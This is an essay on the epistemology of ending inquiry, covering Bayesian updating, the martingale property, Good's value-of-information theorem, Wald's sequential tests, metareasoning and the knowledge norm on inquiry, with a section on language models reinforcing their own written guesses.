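# When a Reasoning Agent Should Stop Updating Its Conclusions

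## What it means to stop updating a conclusion

Inquiry is trying to answer a question by gathering evidence or thinking over evidence already held. No person, institution or machine can inquire forever, so each must at some point decide whether to continue, settle on an answer, or refuse to consider further arguments. Philosophers disagree about when stopping is rational. Some say it is rational when more thought would take more effort than its benefits justify. Others say it is rational once the inquirer knows the answer, or once their principles and particular judgments fit together. One tradition holds that nobody should ever close a question for good, while another holds that someone who has settled a question may sometimes set new arguments aside. Researchers can now study this old dispute experimentally in AI systems that reason at length before answering, by recording the reasoning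 and measuring how confidence changes.

"Stopping" can mean four different things: gathering no more evidence, thinking no further about the evidence already held, acting on an answer, or refusing to revise the answer when new information arrives. For example, an investigator wants to know whether a factory polluted a village well. She sends off no more samples because the laboratory is expensive, puts the file away after going through it twice, and signs a recommendation that the village switch to another water supply. A month later, the laboratory writes to tell her that a technician mislabelled a batch of vials. She reopens the file and lowers her confidence. She had stopped in the first three senses but could still change her mind. To stop in the fourth sense, she would have had to decide before reading the letter that it could make no difference.

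An agent can also refuse to revise a conclusion while still gathering evidence, thinking it over, and delaying action. A colleague might sample the well every week, keep studying the results, and put off any recommendation, yet explain away each reading that indicates the factory isn't responsible. To others, he looks like the more open-minded of the two.

Jane Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, distinguishes a settled belief from a stable one. On her account, someone who believes a complete answer to a question has closed that question in their mind, and it is incoherent to believe the answer while still wondering about it. Stability is how unlikely the belief is to change, so a settled belief can be fragile. Friedman's rule does not require believers to refuse evidence, and it lets them double-check if they first put the belief on hold. Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, denies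 that believing an answer while inquiring into it is incoherent. He counts a matter as settled when a person is willing to start new inquiries from it, and he thinks checking such a matter is often sensible, as when an inspector makes a random visit to premises that passed his inspection a few days earlier. The two disagree about double-checking, but neither holds that having an answer involves ignoring new evidence.

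Inquiries also end without an answer, and Friedman mentions boredom, interruption and death in *Zetetic Epistemology* (2020). Closing a question is one way of ending an inquiry, in which a person stops inquiring and treats one answer as settled, at least for now. Kraig Martin, however, in *Justified Closure of Inquiry*, counts any deliberate end to evidence gathering that the person does not expect to reverse. In *Conservative Treatment of Evidence* (2022), Alireza Fatollahi describes a mild form of refusal, in which a person sets apparent evidence aside with little or no scrutiny unless it is strong enough to justify reopening the question. Fatollahi holds that a person can believe something without handling evidence this way.

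### Credence, updating and calibration

It is easier to judge whether a change of mind was justified if we can measure how firmly someone holds an answer. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies degrees of belief, measures this with credence, a degree of confidence in a claim from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms. The first is that credences should behave like probabilities, so a person's credences in a full set of rival possibilities should add up to 1. The second, conditionalization, is that when evidence arrives, the person should lower their credence in every possibility it rules out to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again.

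Suppose the investigator is 70% confident that the factory polluted the well, and she can run one more test. The test comes back positive in 80% of cases where the factory did it and in 30% of cases where it did not. Before she sees the result, she divides her credence among four possibilities.

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory polluted the well | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
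| Factory did not | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

If the test is positive, she strikes out the negative column. That leaves 0.56 and 0.09, which add up to 0.65. She divides 0.56 by 0.65 to get her new credence that the factory did it, 0.86. If the test is negative, the same steps give 0.14 divided by 0.35, or 0.40.

She can also work out in advance where she will end up on average. She has a 0.65 chance of moving to 0.86 and a 0.35 chance of moving to 0.40, and the weighted average is 0.70, where she started. The average always matches the starting point because weighting each result by its chance undoes the scaling, which leaves 0.56 plus 0.14, the top row of the table. A better test would spread the two outcomes further apart without changing the average.

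Statisticians call this the martingale property: a rational agent's expected future credence equals its present credence. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), which found widespread violations of the property in AI systems, expresses it as E[Δb | b = p] = 0, where b is the present credence and Δb the coming change. The paper also states it informally as the rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update. The informal version is imprecise. In the well case, a rise is nearly twice as likely as a fall, but the fall would be larger (0.30 against 0.16), so the expected change is still zero.

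The property rules out a common way of talking about further inquiry. An investigator cannot consistently hold a conclusion with 0.70 confidence while being certain that next week's tests will raise it to 0.86, because that certainty should move her to 0.86 today. If 0.70 is her actual confidence, she must allow for results that would lower it.

However, her calculation is only as accurate as her figures. Suppose the test really reads positive at 60% of unpolluted wells, but she still believes the figure is 30%. If 70% really is the right starting point, her credence after the test will average 0.74, and anyone who knew the true rate could have predicted the drift. She would still have followed the rules perfectly, given what she believed. A second standard is therefore calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. According to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and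 colleagues, 2016), of the things a reasoner gives probability p, about that proportion should happen. Someone is poorly calibrated if the things they put at 30% happen 80% of the time.

Someone can meet both standards and still be useless. If factories polluted 70 of a hundred wells, an investigator could assign each well a 0.70 probability of factory pollution and never change it, whatever the tests show. She would be calibrated and her expected change would be zero, but she would violate conditionalization, because a positive test should raise her probability to 0.86. Checking the martingale property can reveal updating that leans one way, but not, on its own, a refusal to update.

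No particular credence marks the point where a question closes. In Friedman's example, someone tosses four fair coins out of sight. A person who hasn't seen the result should be 0.9375 confident that the coins did not all land heads, but can still reasonably wonder whether they did.

### Changing one's mind by thought alone

Conditionalization describes how to update on new evidence, such as a test result, but deliberation adds no new evidence. Suppose the investigator's file already holds a survey showing that groundwater takes nine years to travel from the factory to the well, and a permit showing that the factory opened six years ago. She has read both but never connected them. When she does, her credence falls from 0.70 to almost zero. She has no new evidence to conditionalize on, yet the change is plainly an improvement.

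An ideal Bayesian would never have been at 0.70. To explain why, Garrabrant and colleagues compare two kinds of uncertainty about a computer's output. The output might depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which nobody has worked out. More thinking can settle the digit but not the coin toss. Standard probability theory, however, doesn't allow any doubt about the digit in the first place, because a coherent reasoner must give B at least as much credence as A if A implies B. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because a mathematical truth follows from anything, so the ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Such a reasoner has already drawn every consequence of what it knows, so gathering evidence is the only thing it can stop too early.

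One reply is that real people fall short of the ideal and are irrational to that extent. The usual argument for coherence gives this some support. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so the buyer is certain to lose $5. But the argument sets too high a standard for beliefs about logic and mathematics. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's observation that a bookmaker can set up a sure loss by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. That difference in knowledge is weak grounds for calling the reasoner irrational.

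The psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, treats the puzzle as one about learning in general, where a learner comes to know something new without taking in new information. Her example is a person who knows that today is Wednesday, and knows not to use a certain parking lot on Wednesdays, but hasn't realized that they should avoid it today. Lombrozo's answer is that thinking gives people access to knowledge they already held but could not yet use. This fits the investigator well, and it makes "the evidence she has" less definite than it sounds, because what she can use depends on how long she has thought.

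Garrabrant and colleagues partly answer whether the martingale property carries over to thinking. They describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them as it computes. They treat each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Their central requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits. Roughly, if prices drifted in a predictable direction, a trader could profit repeatedly, for example by buying before a rise and selling after it. From this requirement they prove the "No Expected Net Update" theorem, which says that the algorithm's current probability for a statement comes to match its expected probability after more computation.

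So a reasoner facing a hard problem can expect its beliefs to become more accurate without expecting them to go up or down. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. An investigator halfway through a file can use the theorem as a standard to aim at, but has no assurance of meeting it.

### When a system reads its own reasoning

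Language models are an unusual case of learning by thinking because they do much of their thinking in writing. A language model is a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces text one word at a time, predicting each from the text so far. A chain of thought is the text it writes this way while working towards an answer. An AI agent is a system in which software connects a language model to tools, such as a search engine or a programming environment, and runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours or days.

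Writing down the steps can help an agent correct its answer. Lombrozo gives the example of GPT-4, a model from 2023, answering whether 420 is 60% of 700. It first wrote that it was not, then multiplied 700 by 0.60, got 420, and withdrew its first answer. Once the product was in the text, the model could use it in later predictions. This is part of why step-by-step reasoning helps, since a chain of short inferences tends to be more reliable than a single large one.

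The same loop can lead a model to treat its own guesses as evidence. Its input may contain laboratory figures, a user's question and its own guesses, all in the same form, and predicting the next word does not guarantee that the model will give a guess less weight than a measurement. Suppose the investigator writes "the factory probably did it" in her notebook when her probability is 0.70, then reads the line a week later and gives it the weight of a positive test. Her probability rises to 0.86, and to 0.94 if she does it again, though she has learned nothing new from the well. Anyone who knew her habit could have predicted both increases, which violates the martingale property.

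Some measurements suggest that models are vulnerable to this. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which later text becomes more probable because it agrees with earlier text, whatever the quality of the reasoning. In one example, the probability starts at 16%, while the calculation is still uncertain, and rises to near-certainty. Across 440 responses from three models, the researchers compared each step's probability given all the preceding text with its probability given only the nearby text. The gap grew steadily with position in the response. A growing gap does not necessarily indicate error, because the last line of a sound proof should also be easier to predict from the whole proof than from the line above it.

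In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five older open models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. Every model predicted the next word more confidently when reading its own answers. The effect was missing in the one model they also tested before its training as an assistant. The models evidently detect, in some form, that a text is their own. A careful reasoner would need that information to discount the text, but the models become more confident about what comes next. This confidence is about wording, though, and a model could be sure how its sentence will end while remaining unsure of its conclusion, such as who polluted a well.

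The risk of mistaking a guess for a fact lasts longer for an agent on a long task, because it typically writes notes and summaries for its own later use, and a summary can easily omit the word "probably". Many steps later, the agent may read that the factory polluted the well, in the same file as the test results, with no sign that the claim about the factory began as a guess.

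## Stop when further thought costs more than it is likely to gain

On the simplest account of when to stop, a person should keep inquiring until the next step is unlikely to improve the outcome enough to justify the time, money and attention it would take. This explains why a sensible person might spend a month on a question about drinking water and ten seconds on one about lunch. The account also allows exact calculation in simple cases.

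### What a piece of evidence is worth

Suppose the investigator, still 70% confident that the factory polluted the well, has to deliver a verdict. A correct verdict is worth 100 and a wrong one 0. If she decides now, she blames the factory and can expect 70. If she tests first, she blames the factory after a positive result, which raises her confidence in its guilt to 86%, and clears it after a negative result, which lowers her confidence to 40%. On average, testing first is worth 77.

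The difference of 7 is the test's value of information, how much better she can expect the decision to turn out if she runs the test first. If the test is the only one available and costs more than 7, she should skip it. If a correct verdict were worth 1,000, the same test would be worth 70.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof and describes several forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on a lot of evidence to one based on a little, if each is correct given its evidence. Good answered that people who act on the probability based on more evidence can expect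 to do at least as well, whatever they care about.

The well case contains the whole idea of the proof. The table shows how much each verdict contributes to the expected value under each test result.

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the factory | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Clear the factory | 9 | 21 | 30 |

If she decides now, she must choose one row and accept both of its entries, so the best total she can get is 70. If she tests first, she can choose the better entry in each column, 56 and 21, for a total of 77. Choosing column by column is never worse, because she can still choose the same row both times. In symbols, if f(j, k) is the contribution of option j under result k, then Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

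The two sides are equal when the same option is best whatever the result. If she had started at 0.90, a negative test would have lowered her credence only to 0.72. She would have blamed the factory either way, so the test would have been worth nothing to her, even though it could have changed her credence considerably. This test can change her verdict only if she starts between about 0.27 and 0.78.

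Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. The proof depends on assumptions that can fail, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms identifies in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that checking something does not ruin it, as happens in a comedy film when Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. Another is that the person expects to update correctly and then choose the best option. A prisoner whose captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows would do better to skip the experiment.

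The theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which ranks acts partly by what they indicate. Skyrms illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, in which someone can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that he would take it alone. If he follows evidential decision theory, he would refuse a free look inside the closed box because, whatever he saw, he would then take both boxes, and taking both is a sign that the closed one is empty.

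Even when all its assumptions hold, Good's theorem does not support a policy of always taking free evidence. Skyrms points out that if more evidence were always available and the decision could always wait, someone who followed that policy would never act. Good compared deciding now with deciding after one more observation, and both end in a decision. A policy for deliberating has to be judged as a whole, including the chance that it never produces an answer. One remedy is a time limit with a default choice.

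### When to stop a series of tests

If the investigator can test repeatedly, the value of the second test depends on the first result. After a positive result, her probability that the factory is responsible is 0.86, and another test of the same kind is worth nothing because she would still blame the factory even if it came back negative. After a negative result, her probability is 0.40, and another test is worth 14. Ordering two tests in advance would waste money most of the time.

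Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives a general procedure for such cases. The procedure tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a second laboratory offers a chemical fingerprint test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the factory is responsible. Each result against the factory multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each result in its favour divides it by 4.

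Before starting, the investigator decides how often she is willing to be wrong. If she accepts a 5% chance of blaming an innocent factory and a 5% chance of clearing a guilty one, her upper limit is about 0.95/0.05, or 19, and her lower limit is about 1/19. She starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each test. She blames the factory if the ratio reaches 19, clears it if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise tests again. A lead of two results gives a ratio of 16 and a lead of three gives 64, so she stops as soon as one side is three ahead.

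With this rule she will be wrong once in 65 cases, because the ratio jumps well past 19 when it crosses the limit. She will need just under five tests on average. If she had to fix the number of tests in advance and go with the majority result, she would need eleven to be as reliable. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, this method commonly needs at most half as many observations as a test with a fixed number. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

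That proof covers a choice between two exact hypotheses. If the truth lies somewhere between them, as it might if the factory caused only part of the pollution, the procedure can need more tests on average than one that fixes the number in advance.

### Stopping when the answer suits

Anyone free to choose when to stop could wait until the evidence happens to favour the answer they want. Suppose the investigator dislikes the factory's owner and decides to repeat the fingerprint test until the ratio reaches 19 against the factory, and to stop for no other reason. It seems she could use this method to convict anyone, guilty or not.

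If she counts the results honestly, her chance of ever reaching a ratio of 19 against an innocent factory is at most 1/19, or about 5%, however long she continues. Every sequence of results that first brings the ratio to 19 or more is at least 19 times as probable if the factory is guilty as if it is innocent. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1 if the factory is guilty, so they add up to at most 1/19 if it is innocent. With this test, the chance is exactly 1 in 64, because she needs a lead of three. In the other 63 cases, she never reaches 19 and keeps paying for tests forever.

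Some common methods lack this protection. A researcher who runs a conventional significance test after every observation and stops at the first significant result will almost certainly find one eventually, even when there is no effect.

The martingale property gives the investigator similar protection. If, by her own estimate, she has probability q of ever reaching 0.95, her expected final credence is at least 0.95q. That cannot exceed her starting credence of 0.70, so q is at most 0.74. If she reaches 0.95, that is the right credence for someone with her evidence and starting point, even though she stopped because she liked the number.

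Statisticians call the feared abuse "reasoning to a foregone conclusion". In *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (online 2022) give conditions under which no investigator can design an experiment that is certain to lower the probability of a chosen hypothesis. They extend the result to onlookers who accept the same statistical model but start with different credences. The result requires probabilities to be countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. It can fail for the "improper" starting credences that some statisticians use, which spread belief evenly over an infinite range.

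In practice, counting the same evidence more than once is a greater danger. If the investigator enters every result twice, a true lead of two is enough to take her recorded ratio past 19. Her chance of ever blaming an innocent factory rises from 1 in 64 to 1 in 16, which is above the 1 in 19 limit. If she enters every result three times, a lead of one is enough, and the chance is 1 in 4. If she re-enters only the results she likes, she is certain to be able to blame an innocent factory, because sooner or later the test will wrongly point to it and she can count that result again until the ratio is as high as she wants.

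Someone going over an argument for the fifth time can count the same evidence twice without noticing, and so can a language model rereading its own notes. Neither has a check like the numbers laboratories put on their samples, which make duplicates easy to spot.

### From gathering evidence to thinking

Ayer's puzzle was partly about evidence that a person already has. According to Torsell, Good dealt with this by treating that evidence as a record, and consulting the record as one more observation. Rereading a file is then like running a test, because it takes time and could have different results.

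Skyrms shows that the theorem holds without any outside input, as long as the person regards the coming change of mind as learning. Formally, their present credence in a claim, conditional on ending up at credence x, must be x. It follows that their present credence equals the credence they expect to end up with (the martingale property). Someone who knows what credence they will reach therefore already has it, and nobody can gain from a line of thought "designed to generate good news".

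The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of how to choose what to think about in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its central quantity is the value of computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to AI systems. In one common form, the value of a computation c for a reasoner with beliefs b is

VOC(c, b) = E[maxₐ U(a | b′)] − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c),

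where b′ stands for the beliefs the reasoner might have afterwards and U(a | b) is the expected value of action a given beliefs b. The first term is the expected value of the best action after thinking, and the second is the value of the best action now. The reasoner should do whichever computation has the highest value, and act when none has a positive value.

Suppose the investigator hasn't yet compared the groundwater survey with the factory's permit. She thinks there is a 10% chance that an hour with the file would prove the factory innocent. If the hour turned up nothing, her credence in its guilt should rise from 0.70 to about 0.78. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 77.8 = 80 if she checks the file first, compared with 70 if she decides now. The hour is worth 10, more than the original laboratory test was, and she should spend it on the file unless she would lose more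 than 10 by doing so.

Few people make such calculations. The economist Herbert Simon proposed a simpler rule, which he called satisficing, where a person sets a standard in advance and takes the first option that meets it. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), David Thorstad gives the example of a conference-goer who wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that qualifies. This saves effort, but she may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one for $149.

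An inquirer who accepts the first explanation that fits the facts runs a similar risk, since the answer may depend on which explanation came to mind first. Wald's limits are also standards set in advance, but they come from the error rates the inquirer is willing to accept. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes Simon's work as an account of how many people and organisations behave that did not produce a general theory of how they should.

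Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) is a philosophical attempt at such a theory. In a Syndicate symposium on the book, Thorstad restates its main claim that people should inquire in whatever way is best, judged by the evidence they have. Knowledge and understanding count among the benefits, so an inquiry can be worthwhile even when no decision depends on it. Philosophers dispute whether this makes the norms of inquiry practical rather than epistemic.

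Thorstad's *Inquiry and the epistemic* distinguishes inquiring well from reaching the right conclusion. Its example is a lone lifeguard who sees a dozen swimmers caught in a riptide and immediately goes to save the nearest. A longer look would have shown her that someone else needed help more. She was right not to take that look, because delay was dangerous, but she still chose the wrong swimmer. The same distinction applies to belief. If the village needs an answer today, the investigator may be right to stop after one positive test, but the deadline is not evidence for the answer, so she should still be no more than 0.86 confident.

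In the Syndicate symposium, the philosopher Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's standard is too demanding. If people must always make the best use of an hour, and the welfare of others counts heavily, reading celebrity gossip is nearly always irrational. Thorstad replies that people can often find good options even when they can't identify the best one, and that a theory of inquiry ought to rule out trivial inquiries. The first reply is more useful for deciding when to stop. If the investigator spends another hour on the well, she gives up whatever else she could do with it. She could never list all the alternatives, so she has to make do with a rough estimate of their value.

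### Can a reasoner estimate the value of its own thinking?

Estimating the value of more thought itself takes thought. In Thorstad's example, someone deciding how much to save for retirement could choose an amount now or deliberate first. But she could deliberate in several ways, so perhaps she should first think about which to use, and about how to make that choice, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian note that deciding how best to deliberate is often harder than the original problem.

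One reply is to use an approximation that takes less computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, and that researchers have instead used "myopic" methods, which consider only the immediate gain from the next step. These methods can stop too early. Suppose the investigator's original test costs 8, and she can repeat it. A single test gains only 7, so a myopic investigator would not run it. But she could plan to test once, and test again only if the first result is negative. That plan raises the expected value of her verdict from 70 to 81.9 at an average cost of 10.8, a net gain of 1.1.

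Computers can learn to do better than this. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, developed an algorithm that learns how to choose computations. It relies on the fact that a computation's true value lies between the myopic estimate and the value of knowing everything. The researchers report near-optimal results on three kinds of problem, including deciding when to stop computing. In a simulated emergency, the method was still worth using after they counted the time it spent choosing what to compute. So the regress does not always make the approach useless, but they had defined the problems and payoffs in advance, whereas someone with an open-ended question has to guess at both.

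Russell and Subramanian offer a more general reply by asking which program would do best overall, given the machine it runs on and the problems it will face. The agent can then follow that program without having to find the best amount of thought for each decision. People do something similar when they adopt a rule such as sleeping on any large purchase. Somebody still has to choose the rule, but they can do it once, at leisure, and use it many times. I think this largely answers the regress objection for familiar kinds of decision.

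A harder problem is that the reasoner whose judgment is in doubt also makes the estimate. Someone who is wrongly confident will see little value in checking. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.70 but the investigator is at 0.90. She will calculate that the original test is worth nothing, when it is worth 7. Thorstad discusses a well-known puzzle with the same structure. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The tempting answer is ten cents, and a person who finds it obvious has no apparent reason to do the calculation that would show it is five.

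Thorstad responds that a sensible policy will occasionally lead to mistakes of this kind. Avoiding them all would require checking every quick judgment, which would take more effort than it is worth. The puzzle's numbers were also chosen to mislead, and people tend not to make the mistake when the numbers are different. This is a fair defence of quick thinking in general, but it doesn't help someone find out whether they are making such a mistake now.

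For that they need a check that does not depend on how confident they feel. The investigator could look up how often she has been right in the past when she felt 90% sure, or let a colleague set the number of tests before she sees any results. Both work best for questions that come up often and eventually get a clear answer. If nobody has settled a question before, there may be no record, and a reasoner who stops because the expected gain looks small may be stopping only because it is overconfident. AI systems that stop when their confidence is high enough have the same problem.

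### Evidence that arrives after stopping

Even with perfect estimates, the investigator would only know when to stop paying for evidence. When the laboratory writes to tell her about the mislabelled vials, she has already closed the file because another round of tests would have cost too much. She should still read the letter, by the same reasoning that justified stopping, because reading it takes a minute and might change her verdict.

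She could justify ignoring letters if hundreds came every day and few were worth reading. That justification depends on how much of her attention they would take, so it would no longer apply if an assistant offered to sort them. It also would not give her a reason to leave her credence unchanged after reading one.

The theory allows a stronger kind of refusal only when a person expects the input to damage their judgment. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who knows that the sirens' song will make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. He does not regard this change as learning, so Good's theorem gives him no reason to listen, and he takes precautions against hearing the song or acting on it. These precautions make sense because he has good grounds for distrusting the song before he hears it. The theory takes that distrust as given and does not explain how to distinguish input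 that would damage a person's judgment from criticism that is correct.

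## Stop when you know the answer

On the cost-based account, the investigator stops testing the well because another test would cost more than it is worth, so she could have a reason to start again if the laboratory cut its prices. Many philosophers think inquiry ends more naturally, when the inquirer knows the answer. People inquire to find something out, so on this view someone who knows the answer has nothing left to look for, even if looking is free.

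### Why knowing and wondering conflict

Friedman's rule against believing an answer to a question while still wondering about it has a counterpart for knowledge, which forbids inquiring into a question while knowing its answer. Part of the case for this norm is that it sounds strange to admit to doing both. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, imagines someone who says they know who won the 2016 presidential election but are curious about who won it. Politeness can't explain the oddity, because describing someone else this way also sounds odd. Willard-Kyle (2022), in *Valuable ignorance*, gives the example of fans who know that the Yankees are winning and wonder whether the Yankees are winning.

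In Friedman's explanation, an action is an inquiry only if the person doing it wants to find something out, which means having an attitude such as curiosity or wonder towards a question. Someone who walks to the stove and looks at the dial might be finding out whether the stove is on or whether the dial is dirty, or they might be rehearsing a dance. Friedman argues that anyone with such an attitude is suspending judgment, meaning they have not committed to an answer. Someone who knows the answer has committed to it, so a person who knows and inquires at once is both committed and uncommitted on the same question.

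Strictly, the norm rules out only inquiring into a question while knowing the answer, so a person could comply by giving up the knowledge and continuing to inquire. Willard-Kyle points out that nobody who finds their keys throws them away to keep searching. We search for things in order to have them and wonder about questions in order to know the answers, so once we know an answer, we should normally stop wondering.

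Kelp (2021), in *Inquiry, Knowledge, and Understanding*, argues that this purpose is part of what inquiry is. He thinks knowledge is the constitutive aim of inquiry into a specific question, meaning that nobody can inquire into the question without that aim. For broad phenomena such as the origin of species, the constitutive aim is understanding. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, gives the example of a detective who studies a blood-spattered wall through a magnifying glass but isn't trying to find out who committed the crime. She isn't inquiring, even though she appears to be. Kelp compares inquiry with chess, where the aim is checkmate and the rules determine which moves are legal. He thinks inquiry also has norms for its moves, which include opening and closing a question.

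Kelp argues in *Inquiry, Knowledge, and Understanding* that inquiry aims at knowledge and not just true belief. The argument uses the kind of case that the philosopher Edmund Gettier made famous, in which someone has good reasons for a true belief but is right by luck. Suppose the laboratory swaps the investigator's vials with another village's, and its report blames the factory, which happens to be guilty. Her belief is true and she has good reasons for it. But a colleague who found out about the swap could sensibly tell her to test again, so she has not properly closed the question.

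### The person who keeps going back to the stove

Friedman's main example is someone who turns off the stove after breakfast and then keeps checking it. They look at the dial on the way out, go back to feel the burner, phone a neighbour to take a look, and then send a friend because they're unsure about the neighbour. This obviously wastes a morning, but Friedman asks whether anything else is wrong with it, since each check adds a little more evidence.

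Her answer depends on what happens in each round. A person can only re-check something they already believe, so they start out believing that the stove is off. Then they begin to doubt it, suspend judgment, check the stove, and go back to believing that it is off. Their evidence has to justify each belief and each suspension of judgment at the time they adopt it.

Friedman allows that the same evidence can sometimes justify either believing something or suspending judgment about it. Someone who knows an address may reasonably keep believing it, or suspend judgment and look it up again, so Friedman doesn't object to double-checking as such. But evidence can also become too good to justify suspending judgment. She imagines a party guest who has been chatting with Joe on the sofa, goes to fetch snacks, and tells the host that she is agnostic about whether Joe is there. Friedman calls circumstances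 like the guest's "suspension-proof". If every check on the stove improves the evidence, the checker will eventually reach this point, and after that they can reopen the question only by suspending judgment when their evidence doesn't justify it.

Friedman does not claim to know exactly where the point lies. Knowing the answer can't be enough to reach it, since it can be legitimate to double-check what you know. She tentatively suggests that people reach it roughly when they know the answer and are fully aware that they know. Past that point, she thinks there is a serious objection to inquiring further, even if the person knows that available evidence would strengthen their position. This goes beyond the cost-based account. Good's theorem implies that a free test is at worst useless to someone making a decision, whereas Friedman finds fault with the state of mind of a person who orders one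 past that point.

Like her rule about belief, this argument gives people no reason to refuse evidence. If the building's superintendent happens to phone with news about the stove, they can listen.

### The surgeon who checks the file again

The best-known counterexample to the norm comes from the philosopher Jessica Brown. Haziza's *Inquiring and Making Sure* discusses a version in which a surgeon, Evelyn, has spent the morning studying a patient's file and knows that she has to remove the left kidney. Just before scrubbing in, she checks the file one last time. Almost everyone thinks she is right to do so, and many patients would be alarmed by a surgeon who refused to check again because she already knew.

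The cost-based account easily explains this case. If Evelyn thinks there is one chance in a thousand that she has the wrong kidney in mind, a one-minute check that would catch the mistake is worth making as long as the mistake would be worse than losing a thousand minutes. The case is harder to explain on the knowledge account, because she seems to be inquiring, sensibly, into something she knows.

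Woodard argues in *Why Double-Check?* that people can double-check what they already know. Most philosophers accept that people can know things without being absolutely certain of them, since otherwise people would know very little. So a person who knows she locked the door may still try the handle to become certain, or to find out whether she really did know.

Another benefit is resilience, which is how well a credence holds up when new evidence arrives. In Woodard's example, a traveller remembers packing a small bottle of sriracha on Monday but checks his bag on Thursday so that he won't start to doubt it before he leaves on Saturday. In the well case, if the investigator starts at 0.70 and two fingerprint tests point to the factory, her credence rises to 0.97, but it falls to 0.90 if she learns that one result is void. With four such results, her credence would be 0.998, and losing one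 would lower it only to 0.993.

Checking can also make a belief more sensitive to error, so that the person would be less likely to hold it if it were false. Woodard describes scientists who know from light microscopy that blood platelets contain structures called dense bodies, and who check with an electron microscope. The two instruments work on different physical principles, so a flaw in one is unlikely to affect the other. Weatherson, following the philosopher Guido Melchior, thinks that sensitivity is a large part of what checking is for. He imagines a man who wonders whether his excellent coffee scales are still accurate. It makes sense for him to weigh the beans again on an older, less reliable set, which might give a different reading if the good scales were wrong. Using the good scales again would be silly because they would repeat the error. For the same reason, Evelyn should read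 the file again and not rely on her memory of it.

Woodard also disputes the evidence from language. It sounds odd to say "I know I bought the tickets, but I wonder whether I did", but not to say that you know you bought them and are double-checking to be sure. She suggests that people rarely aim for more than knowledge, so a speaker who does sounds odd until they explain why.

### Does the surgeon still know while she is checking?

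Defenders of the norm can agree that Evelyn should check, but they can deny that she knows the answer while she checks. On Friedman's view, she suspends judgment when she reopens the file and believes again when she closes it. She therefore knows the answer before and after she inquires, but not during the inquiry.

Woodard replies with an example of two students taking a mathematics exam. Alysha has prepared thoroughly and finishes early, so she goes over her answers. Brad prepared less and is still writing when time runs out. Both know the answers to many of the questions. If checking suspends knowledge, then Alysha's care means that in the last ten minutes she does not know those answers while Brad does, which is hard to accept. The view would also make beliefs very unstable, since people would lose them whenever they took the possibility of a mistake seriously, even though their evidence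 had not changed.

Other philosophers think that what people know depends partly on their practical situation. On one such view, someone knows a thing only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true. Woodard illustrates the view with LeBron, who believes that the train at platform A is going to Manhattan. Taking the wrong train would be a minor nuisance, and checking would be an even smaller one. If LeBron acted as if his belief were true, he wouldn't check. But he should check, so on this view he doesn't know that the train is going to Manhattan. The same reasoning would show that Evelyn doesn't know which kidney to remove.

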